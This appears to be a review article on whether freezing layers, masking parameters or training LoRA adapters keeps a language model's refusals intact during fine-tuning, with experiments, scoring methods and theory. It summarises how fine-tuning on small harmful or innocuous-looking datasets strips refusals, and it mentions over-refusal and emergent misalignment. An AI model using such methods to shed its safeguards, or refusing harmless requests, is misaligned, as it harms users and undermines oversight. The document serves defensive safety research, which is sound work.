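# Whether freezing layers or parameters during fine-tuning preserves a neural network's safety behavior

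## How fine-tuning erodes refusals, and what it means to freeze part of a network

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained neural network on a smaller, more specific dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on clinical notes, or a software firm on its own code, because this costs far less than training a model from nothing. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, call it a routine procedure for ordinary users, and warn that it can remove a model's deliberately built-in refusals of requests for malware, fraud and other harmful help. This can happen even when the new data contain nothing harmful. One proposed remedy is to find the weights that seem to produce the refusals, freeze them so that they cannot change, and train only the rest. Nearly all tests of this idea use open models of about 2 to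 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

The question also comes up in discussions of brain emulations, which are hypothetical computer models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would. An emulation that kept learning might drift from the person's values, and one proposal is to freeze the circuits that carry those values while the others learn.

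### Layers, weights and the residual stream

The language models in these experiments are transformers, the network design behind most current chatbots. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that turns up in many of these experiments, has 32 layers; the larger Qwen2.5-14B has 48. Inside each layer, an attention part moves information between token positions and a feed-forward part, the MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that, with the two parts lumped together, layer $\ell$ does this:

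$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + f_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1};\, \theta_{\ell})$$

Here $f_{\ell}$ is the layer's computation, $\theta_{\ell}$ is the layer's weights, and $h$ is the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure.

Weights are the adjustable numbers in these computations, and most of them are entries in large matrices. The "8B" in a model's name means that it has about eight billion weights. A refusal is a pattern the model learns in training, not a rule such as "do not help with malware" that someone wrote into the weights. Given a harmful request, the model assigns a high probability to words that begin an apology.

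Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a network that continues text well but does not consistently refuse. The next stage is alignment. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) describes it as supervised training on curated demonstrations, followed by preference optimization, in which the model learns from judgments about which of several answers is better. The resulting aligned model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. "Safety behavior" means what such a model does when it should hold back, which in most of these experiments means refusing.

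### What fine-tuning and freezing do to the weights

Fine-tuning starts from the aligned model's weights $\theta$ and searches for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the answers in the new dataset more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

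where $u_i$ is the user's message in example $i$, $a_i$ is the answer the model should learn to give, and $s_i$ is the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The training program works in small steps. It takes a handful of examples, calculates for every weight which direction of change would lower the sum (the gradient), and nudges the weight that way. In full fine-tuning every weight may move.

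The sum includes only the new examples. If they are all arithmetic problems, no term in it measures how the model now answers a request for malware. Refusals can therefore erode while every metric the developer sees improves.

Freezing constrains fine-tuning by requiring $\Delta\theta_j = 0$ for every weight $j$ in a set $F$ chosen by the developer. Training skips these weights at each step, so they keep their original values. $F$ may contain consecutive layers or individual matrix entries scattered through the network. With low-rank adapters, a popular method that uses few computing resources, $F$ contains all the original weights, and training changes only small matrices added beside them.

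### The 2023 baseline and later confirmations

Qi and colleagues tested two older aligned models: Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only by uploading data to OpenAI. They fine-tuned all of the Llama model's parameters. They tested both models on 330 harmful requests that were kept separate from the training data, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the share of requests whose answers were rated 5 before and after fine-tuning. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

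| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting figures differ between rows because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The Llama run with ten harmful examples updated the weights only five times, whereas safety training had used thousands or millions of data points. Harmless data did less damage, and it weakened protection more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories.

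Mixing refusals into the training data only partly restored GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety. Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones lowered the rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%. With 500 safety examples added to Alpaca, the rate was 19.7%, still more than three times the original 5.5%.

Newer models behave similarly. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2026) measured attack success, the share of harmful test prompts that a model does not refuse. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose from 1.5% to 95.5% after five passes over 100 harmful examples. In separate runs on harmless data, it rose to 14.5% after twenty passes over grade-school mathematics and to 45.0% after twenty over database code. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, it rose from 23.6% before fine-tuning to 62.4% after training on the code data. The highest figure for a small harmless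 dataset is 85.7% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, reported in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) as the maximum across several model families and datasets.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. Qi and colleagues suggested that the network forgets its earlier training or that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Others attribute the effect to a few unusual examples whose gradients oppose the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested that idea by fine-tuning on the examples that conflicted most with safety, those that conflicted least, and a random sample, and all three broke refusals to a similar degree. They propose that the model still recognizes a harmful request but that this recognition no longer leads to a refusal. In the residual stream after fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still rose through the middle and late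 layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher. They also found that a fixed refusal-style opening could cut attack success by 50% without changing any weights. If they are right, freezing only the parameters used to recognize harmful requests would not be enough to preserve refusals. However, this is one group's account, and the disagreement over where in the network refusals are located recurs in most experiments on freezing.

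### Where the training data come from

A freeze that preserves refusals during fine-tuning on ordinary data may be useless against someone trying to defeat it, so the source of the data matters as much as which weights are frozen.

In the first case, a developer fine-tunes on entirely harmless data, so a content filter has nothing to catch, and nobody is trying to weaken the refusals. The damage is real, but its size is hard to pin down. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the mathematics set GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues report the rise to 14.5%, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes substantial degradation in the same model and in Gemma-2-2B, though less than harmful data cause. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) chose their training settings by how well the model learned its task, as a working developer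 would. The rate of harmful answers on Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. On Qwen-3-4B, which started out much less safe, the same dataset lowered the rate from 27.0% to 8.5%. Harmless fine-tuning therefore tends to erode refusals, but not always, and a defense tested only on harmless data has not been tested very hard.

A company that fine-tunes models for customers may also receive a dataset that contains a few harmful examples by accident. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) represent this case with a hundred examples, of which five are harmful. They argue that a provider can throw away a model trained only on harmful examples, whereas a mixed dataset also teaches the task that the customer is paying for. The dose, meaning the number of harmful examples in the data, is low, and no one has adjusted it to beat the defense.

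An attacker who wants to remove a model's refusals can use more fine-tuning data, choose its content, and find out which weights are frozen. Screening the data offers weak protection. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no overtly harmful content, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of them. Fine-tuning on those ten examples still raised the share of answers given the worst harmfulness rating from zero to 87.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the share reached as high as 72.1% on Llama-2-7b-Chat. Freezing constrains an attacker only if someone else runs the training, because anyone who has downloaded an open model's weights can unfreeze them. The relevant defender is therefore a provider who controls the fine-tuning run and decides which parameters it may change.

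### How researchers score safety

Measuring attack success requires deciding what counts as a refusal. The simplest method is to search each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count any answer without one as a successful attack. This can misclassify both safe and harmful answers. Qi and colleagues describe a request for a post luring gamblers into bigger bets. The model wrote about responsible gambling instead, but the phrase search marked the answer as harmful because it contained no apology. In another case, the model gave instructions for smuggling, and the search marked the answer as safe because it contained the word "illegal".

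The alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads both the request and the answer. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the relevant usage policy and a scale on which 1 means the tested model declined or redirected the conversation and 5 means it did everything the user asked. Papers report the average score or, as in the table above, the share of answers that scored 5. Other papers use a classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that returns only "safe" or "unsafe".

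The choice between phrase matching and a judge hardly matters for a model that has lost almost all of its refusals. For GPT-3.5 Turbo after 100 harmful examples, phrase matching gave 90.9% and the judge 91.8%. After one pass over Alpaca, they gave 44.6% and 31.8%. The two methods differ more on models that have lost only some of their refusals, which is the kind of model a partly successful freeze would produce.

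Lee and colleagues counted the disagreements on a much larger scale. Their phrase matcher and Llama Guard conflicted on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts, a little more than one in ten. In 8,917 of these, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe; in the other 736, the answer contained a refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it unsafe. One of their damaged models, asked to teach people how to harass others online, replied that it is best to be respectful and kind. That answer doesn't help anyone harass others, yet under phrase matching it counts as a lost refusal. Lee and colleagues therefore report refusal and unsafe output separately and never calculate one from the other. If a paper reports only one of them, readers can't tell whether the model has become dangerous or has only stopped using refusal phrases.

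Judge models can misclassify broken text as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, after which it tended to answer even safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard rated many of these letters unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. The researchers attribute the rise to lost ability, which the classifier misclassified as lost safety. The choice of test prompts can also reverse a result. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Small differences between a frozen and an unfrozen model are therefore suspect, especially when they come from a single benchmark.

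None of these scores penalizes a model that refuses everything, so careful experiments also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. A common test is XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Lee and colleagues' unmodified models refused about 4 to 6% of such prompts. One repair they tried on a damaged model raised its refusal of harmful requests to 98%, but the repaired model also refused 66% of the harmless ones.

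## What freezing guarantees and what it leaves open

At each training step, freezing amounts to multiplying the update by zero for some weights and by one for the rest. *Gradient-based Fine-Tuning through Pre-trained Model Regularization* (2025) gives the step for a weight matrix $W$ in a form equivalent to

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t \, \nabla L(W_t) \odot M$$

Here $t$ counts the training steps, $\eta_t$ is the step size, $\nabla L(W_t)$ is the matrix of gradients, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The mask $M$ has the same shape as $W$:

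$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } W_{ij} \text{ is frozen} \\ 1 & \text{if } W_{ij} \text{ is trainable} \end{cases}$$

A developer freezes a whole layer by filling the masks of all its matrices with zeros. A mask can also contain both zeros and ones, which freezes only part of the matrix. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) draws each entry of the mask at random before training and then keeps the mask fixed.

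Each step subtracts zero from a frozen entry, so the entry keeps its starting value whatever the dataset, step size or length of training. But many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, separately from the gradient. If the mask covers only the gradient, weight decay will still gradually shrink the supposedly frozen weights toward zero.

The mask matters only when the program updates the weights. When the model computes an answer, frozen and trainable weights all take part. *Raise a Child in Large Language Model* (2021), which describes an early masking method, counts this as an advantage, because the part in training can draw on the knowledge of the whole network. For safety it is also the weak point. Let $s$ be some measure of how strongly the model leans toward refusing a given prompt. After a small update, $s$ changes by approximately

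$$\Delta s \approx \sum_{j \notin F} \frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta_j} \, \Delta\theta_j$$

where $F$ is again the set of frozen weights. Freezing deletes the terms for the weights in $F$ and puts no limit on the others. Refusals are therefore secure only if the trainable weights have little influence on $s$, or if they happen not to move in a direction that lowers it.

### Frozen blocks at the bottom, middle and top

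How the trainable weights exert that influence depends on where the frozen ones sit.

If a developer freezes the first $k$ layers and the table that turns tokens into vectors, the residual stream after layer $k$ is exactly what it was before fine-tuning for the same text. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the original and fine-tuned models in their runs were identical bit for bit below the frozen boundary. No other placement of a frozen block gives as strong a guarantee about activations. But the layers above $k$ can still change how they use the residual stream. If it contains a clear signal that the request is harmful, they can learn to ignore that signal or cancel it.

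The guarantee also holds only when the input text is identical. Once a fine-tuned model begins its answer with "Sure" where it used to write "I'm sorry", that opening becomes part of its input, so the frozen layers process different text.

When a band of layers in the middle of the stack is frozen, the layers below it can still be trained. If training changes the band's input from $h$ to $h + \delta$, the band computes $B(h + \delta)$ instead of $B(h)$, so its output usually changes even though the function $B$ does not. A detector of harmful requests inside the band may therefore remain intact but fail because the lower layers now represent the request differently. The residual stream also carries $\delta$ to the upper layers, even if the frozen band does not respond to it. Those layers are trainable too, and can learn to process their input differently.

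Freezing the last block prevents training from changing how the model turns its final activations into words, but the earlier layers can still change those activations. An aligned model already answers harmless requests, so its last layers can already produce a helpful reply. To make the model comply with a harmful request, training only has to change the earlier layers so that the activations reaching the frozen block resemble those of a harmless request.

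Experiments are needed to show whether fine-tuning damages safety behavior in the ways that freezing leaves open. In tests by Lee and colleagues it did, and the damage appeared in layers that were still trainable.

### A worked example

A model with three numbers is enough to show how a safety mechanism can stay intact while the behavior disappears. Let the model refuse whenever

$$s = 4h - 2 + v$$

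is above 0. The detector output $h$ is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. A developer freezes the detector and the weight 4, and treats the constant −2 as fixed. Only $v$, which starts at 0, can change.

| Value of $v$ | Score, harmful prompts | Score, harmless prompts | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before fine-tuning) | 2 | −2 | refuses harmful prompts only |
| −3 | −1 | −5 | refuses nothing |
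| 3 | 5 | 1 | refuses everything |

Training $v$ down to −3 removes every refusal. The frozen parts have kept their values, and the detector still separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly, so an engineer who inspected only the frozen parts would find nothing wrong. The final scores also separate the prompts, since harmful ones score 4 points higher at every value of $v$. A cutoff at −3 would sort them correctly, but the model still uses 0.

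It takes one more assumption to see why training would push $v$ down at all. Let the model refuse with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, which passes one half exactly where $s$ passes 0. If every training example contains a helpful answer, the loss on each is $-\log(1 - p)$, and its gradient with respect to $v$ is simply $p$. The update becomes

$$v_{t+1} = v_t - \eta \, p$$

Since $p$ is always positive, every example lowers $v$, including the harmless ones. At the start, $p$ is about 0.88 for a harmful prompt and 0.12 for a harmless one, so the harmful example lowers $v$ about seven times as much. The model stops refusing harmful prompts when $v$ reaches −2. With very small steps of fixed $\eta$, reaching −2 takes about 17 times as many steps on harmless data alone as on harmful data. This fits the fine-tuning results above, where harmless data did less damage, but a three-number model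 is not enough to show that real networks lose refusals for this reason.

Freezing the last block can fail in the same way. Suppose the readout $4h - 2$ is frozen, $v$ is removed, and the detector is trainable. If training lowers $h$ for harmful prompts from 1 to 0.4, their score falls to −0.4 and the model again stops refusing them.

Real models do show a gap between recognizing harm and refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) scored instructions by how harmful they appeared from the model's internal activations. Many harmful instructions that the models accepted still scored as harmful, and harmless instructions that they refused scored as harmless. Lee and colleagues' result is closer to the worked example. After harmful fine-tuning, a simple classifier could still separate harmful from harmless prompts by their activations, although its threshold from before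 fine-tuning often failed.

One way to protect the toy model is to limit how far $v$ may travel. If $v$ must stay between −1 and 1, harmful prompts always score at least 1 and harmless ones at most −1, so the behavior cannot change. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove a more general statement of this kind. They require the fine-tuned weights $\theta$ to stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of the aligned weights $\theta_s$ and show that

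$$G_s(\theta) \le G_s(\theta_s) + L_s \, \epsilon$$

where $G_s$ measures how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible on the safety data, and $L_s$ is a limit on how steeply that loss can change near $\theta_s$. Freezing supplies no such $\epsilon$ for the weights it leaves trainable.

The bound assumes that $L_s$ exists, and it allows a large loss of safety if $L_s$ is large. It also applies to an average loss, which need not track the number of refusals. When Chen and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B, tighter limits on distance preserved more of the earlier alignment but left the model less room to learn the new task. Their alignment data came from Orca, a collection of general instructions for tasks such as summarization and reasoning, so the experiment did not measure refusals directly.

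### How much a small trainable part can do

Research on networks with very few trainable parameters gives reasons to doubt that freezing nearly all of a model leaves too little trainable to undo its refusals. However, most of this research concerns other tasks, and much of it concerns networks unlike a chatbot.

The classic experiment uses BatchNorm, a component of many image classifiers. BatchNorm brings each feature in the network to a standard range, multiplies it by a trainable scale $\gamma$, and adds a trainable shift $\beta$. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze every other weight at its random starting value and trained only the scales and shifts. In a 110-layer network, this left about 8,300 of the 1.7 million parameters (0.48%) trainable. The network reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared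 with 10% for guessing and 93.3% when all the parameters were trained. An 866-layer network trained the same way reached 82%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the best network placed the right class among its top five guesses for only 32% of the images.

These networks worked partly by switching off frozen features. Between a quarter and a third of the trainable scales ended up very close to zero, and Frankle and colleagues could set those scales to exactly zero without affecting accuracy. A frozen feature has no effect on the network if a trainable scale multiplies its output by zero. Fine-tuning could in principle switch off a frozen safety feature in the same way, though this experiment did not test safety.

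The kind of parameter mattered more than the count. As a control, Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per channel (one feature map in an image network) instead of the two BatchNorm parameters, scale and shift. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 17 to 21 percentage points, and top-five accuracy on ImageNet never passed 4%. They had to train between 8 and 16 random weights per channel to match the accuracy of BatchNorm training on CIFAR-10. A claim that a defense freezes 99% of a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the other 1% does. Frankle and colleagues tested only one main type of image network, with standard training settings, and suggested trying transformers in future work.

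*The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos, 2023) proves that, with probability 1, a network with frozen random weights can compute exactly the same function as a smaller target network for some choice of scales and shifts. Both networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The target can be any such network with $l$ layers, each $d$ units wide, and the frozen network has twice as many layers, with every other layer widened to $d^2$ units. The theorem assumes inputs of length at most 1 and target weight matrices of norm at most 1.

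The proof rebuilds the target one layer at a time, using two random layers for each. Large shifts in the wider layer keep every ReLU input positive, so that nothing gets replaced by zero and the layer acts as a plain matrix multiplication. The shifts in the next layer subtract the constant that this introduces. What remains is the equation

$$W_2 \, \Gamma \, W_1 = W^*$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the frozen random matrices, $W^*$ is the target matrix, and $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the trainable scales. The target has $d^2$ entries and $\Gamma$ has $d^2$ scales, so there are as many unknowns as equations. For random $W_1$ and $W_2$ the system has a unique solution with probability 1.

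This is a weaker threat to freezing than it first appears, because the trainable part is small only relative to the huge frozen network around it. For a target network 100 units wide, the construction uses 10,000 trainable scales to reproduce each layer's 10,000 weights, set among two million frozen random weights. Giannou and colleagues also give a version with skip connections that trades width for depth, and one with mostly zero random weights that needs fewer parameters overall. They leave open the question of transformers and the case that matters most here, in which the frozen network has already learned one task and training moves it to a slightly different one.

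More fundamentally, the theorem shows that suitable scales exist, but not that training will find them. The proof calculates the scales from the target network's weights, whereas gradient descent has no target weights and can only follow the slope of the loss from its starting point. Giannou and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to gradient-based training. A defender therefore can't conclude from the proof that fine-tuning will reach damaging settings, or from one run that fails to reach them that it never will.

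The bias, a constant that a network adds to a unit's input, is most similar to $v$ in the worked example. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) froze all the weights at random values and trained only the biases. They prove that, with a wide enough hidden layer, such a network can with high probability approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs. A very wide random layer is very likely to contain, by chance, a group of units close to the ones needed, and the biases can switch off the others. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues call the proof a "statement of existence" because the widths it uses are enormous.

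They also tested what training could achieve at realistic sizes. They froze one set of random weights in a network with 32,000 hidden units, then trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image-recognition tasks. Training only the 32,000 biases worked about as well on most tasks as training all of the roughly 25 million parameters, and significantly worse on only one. The same frozen weights thus supported seven different behaviors, depending on the biases. However, this network was a single-hidden-layer classifier of small gray images, which is very different from an aligned language model.

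For pretrained language models, the best-known measurements come from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They asked how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. In the simplest version of their method,

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(z)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the full list of pretrained weights, $z$ is a short list of $d$ trainable numbers, and $P$ is a fixed random projection that spreads those few numbers over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension $d_{90}$ is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% accuracy, the cutoff is 76.5%.

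RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, needed 207 adjustable numbers to pass this cutoff on a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 on the same kind of task with questions. Those figures come from a variant of the method that also learns how strongly to change each layer. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. Across a wider set of models, those with more parameters generally had a lower intrinsic dimension, so larger models may need fewer adjustable numbers to change their behavior.

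These numbers come from training under a random projection, not from freezing weights. Under the projection, every weight in the model can move, but all of them must move together in a few fixed patterns. Freezing all but 207 individual weights would produce a very different model, which Aghajanyan and colleagues did not test. The 90% cutoff is also less demanding than it sounds on a yes-or-no task, where always guessing the more common answer gets at least half the cases right.

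*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training even fewer parameters, just 13, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 76% to 91%. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers. Supervised fine-tuning, described in the previous section, reached only 83% with the same 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues think supervised training needs more capacity because the model has to learn every detail of the example answers, even irrelevant ones. They shared the 13 parameters across the layers, so each one altered many weight matrices. Removing refusals might take less capacity than improving at mathematics, but they did not examine that.

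Training a small set of ordinary weights can also be enough if the set is well chosen. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) first used reinforcement learning to train whole models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded which weights changed. Starting again and training only those weights matched or slightly exceeded the original performance. Because it took a full training run to identify the weights, the result gives little evidence about how an arbitrary subset would perform, or what would happen if those weights were frozen and the others trained.

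Some evidence also favors the defender, because it shows that trainable layers cannot always make up for a change elsewhere in the network. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) added noise to one part of an image classifier and then trained only one part to recover the lost accuracy. Training the damaged part, whether it was the first block or the last layer, restored accuracy to about 92%. In several runs that trained a different part, accuracy reached only 27% to 62%.

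However, repairing a noisy classifier is probably harder than removing refusals. Repair has to restore correct answers across ten image classes, whereas in the worked example, lowering a single number by 2 stopped every refusal. The theorems and image experiments can't establish whether refusals are nearly as easy to remove from a real language model. Finding out requires fine-tuning a partly frozen model on data that could weaken its refusals and counting how many remain.

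## Low-rank adapters: frozen original weights and lost refusals

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's original weights and trains low-rank adapters beside them. Developers use it mainly to save memory, but it also provides a test of whether freezing the original weights is enough to preserve refusals. If it were, models fine-tuned with LoRA would continue to refuse.

### How an adapter changes a frozen matrix

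Let $W$ be one weight matrix, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Full fine-tuning may change all $mn$ entries. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $m$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $n$ columns. For an input vector $x$, the layer then computes

$$y = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r} BAx$$

The rank $r$ is usually small, and the developer sets the scaling constant $\alpha$. The standard starting values are random numbers for $A$ and zeros for $B$ (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*). The product $BA$ is therefore zero at first, so the model begins training with exactly its old behavior.

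$A$ first reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers, each a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. $B$ then scales each of its columns by one of those numbers and adds the results. An adapter of rank $r$ can therefore respond to at most $r$ features of the input and change the output in at most $r$ directions, but training can select any features and directions within that limit.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$ together have $2 \times 4096 \times 16 = 131{,}072$, or 0.78% as many. At rank 1 they have 8,192, about 0.05%. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) note in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that the first applications of LoRA adapted only two kinds of attention matrix, but the usual practice now is to adapt all the matrices in the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer.

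After training, a developer can add the adapter to the matrix it sits beside:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$W'$ is the same size as $W$ and, apart from rounding, gives the same output as the two separate pieces for every input. A small case shows how much this can matter. Take $\alpha/r = 1$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

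The frozen matrix $W$ alone passes both features of the input to the next layer, but the sum of $W$ and the adapter passes only the first. Any later layers that needed the second feature to recognize a harmful request no longer receive it, although no stored entry of $W$ has changed. We can therefore infer very little about the function the layer now computes from the fact that the original weights are frozen. Freezing the lowest layers outright at least keeps their activations the same for the same text, which LoRA with an adapter in every layer doesn't guarantee.

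LoRA does guarantee that the change is reversible if $W$ and the adapter are kept in separate files, because deleting the adapter restores the aligned model. Merging the adapter into $W$ removes this option unless someone has saved a copy of $W$. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), for example, the researchers merged adapters trained on misaligned data into the base model and then trained fresh adapters on aligned data, so the frozen weights in the second run already contained the misalignment.

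### What a low-rank change can express

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, asked how high the rank must be before adapters can turn one network into another. Their simplest case is a stack of $L$ layers that only multiply by matrices, so that the whole stack amounts to a single matrix, the product of all the layers. Let $E$ be the difference between the matrix someone wants and this product. With an adapter of rank $R$ on every layer, and some mild conditions on the matrices, the smallest error that any choice of adapters can reach is

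$$\sigma_{RL+1}(E)$$

Here $\sigma_k(E)$ is the $k$-th largest singular value of $E$, which measures how strongly $E$ acts in its $k$-th strongest direction. The formula means that the adapters' ranks add up across layers, so rank-16 adapters in a linear stack of 32 layers can together make any change of rank up to 512.

For networks with ReLU units, Zeng and Lee prove that adapters can reproduce any smaller target network exactly if

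$$R \ge \text{width} \times \frac{\text{depth of the target network}}{\text{depth of the frozen network}}$$

For a transformer to match a target transformer of the same size, an adapter rank of half the embedding size is enough. The embedding size is the length of the residual-stream vector, so for a model with vectors of length 4096, a rank of 2048 is enough. Biderman and colleagues put the usual range of ranks at 8 to 64, so the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary adapter can give a language model any behavior whatsoever.

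The result doesn't offer a defender much comfort either, because half the embedding size is the rank for the worst case, in which the frozen model and the target may have nothing in common. The required rank falls when the two are close, and a model that has merely stopped refusing might differ from the aligned model in only a few directions. But like the theorems about scales and biases, the result shows only that suitable adapters exist, not that training finds them. Zeng and Lee also let the biases change, and they left out skip connections, the additions that create the residual stream, because these made the analysis too hard.

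They contrast LoRA with freezing a layer outright. If the first layer of a random network is frozen and has no adapter, then with probability 1 no training of the later layers can exactly reproduce even a one-layer target. Freezing a layer this way can therefore rule out functions that low-rank adapters in all the layers could still reach. But reproducing a function exactly is far harder than ending refusals, so the contrast may not apply to refusals.

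*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) instead used LoRA to teach models to refuse, and found that this "safety patch" consistently improved safety with negligible loss of general performance. If $W$ does not refuse and $W + BA$ does, then adding $-BA$, an adapter of the same rank, to the patched weights removes the refusals. A low-rank change can therefore be enough to add refusals, and to remove them from models patched this way. This doesn't directly prove anything about most aligned models, which did not get their refusals from a low-rank patch.

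### Lost refusals in Llama 2-Chat 70B

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) ran an early test on a large model in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They froze all the original weights and trained adapters on harmful instructions with compliant answers. On their own benchmark of 783 harmful requests, the original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 (95%) and the fine-tuned one refused 5 (0.6%). On AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful instructions, the fine-tuned model also refused 5.

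Lermen and colleagues scored refusals on their own benchmark more strictly than the phrase matching common at the time. They also had a person read the fine-tuned model's answers, and counted any refusals the phrase matcher had missed. The model also refused few of 103 further requests about copyright, a category missing from the training data. Its refusal rate across both sets was 1.9%.

With every original weight unchanged, the model had lost its refusals but kept its abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, went from 0.82 to 0.83. Qi and colleagues had seen much the same result when they updated all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

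Smaller amounts of harmful data are enough to remove refusals from newer and smaller models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports plain LoRA runs in which 5% of the training examples were explicitly harmful. Attack success reached 94 to 96% on the Llama and Qwen models it tested, and the Llama model had only 3 billion parameters. These results show that freezing the original weights and training adapters beside them does not preserve refusals when the training data includes harmful examples.

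### Changes beyond refusal

Low-rank adapters can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with hidden security holes, gives malicious or reckless answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) then reproduced it with a single rank-1 adapter.

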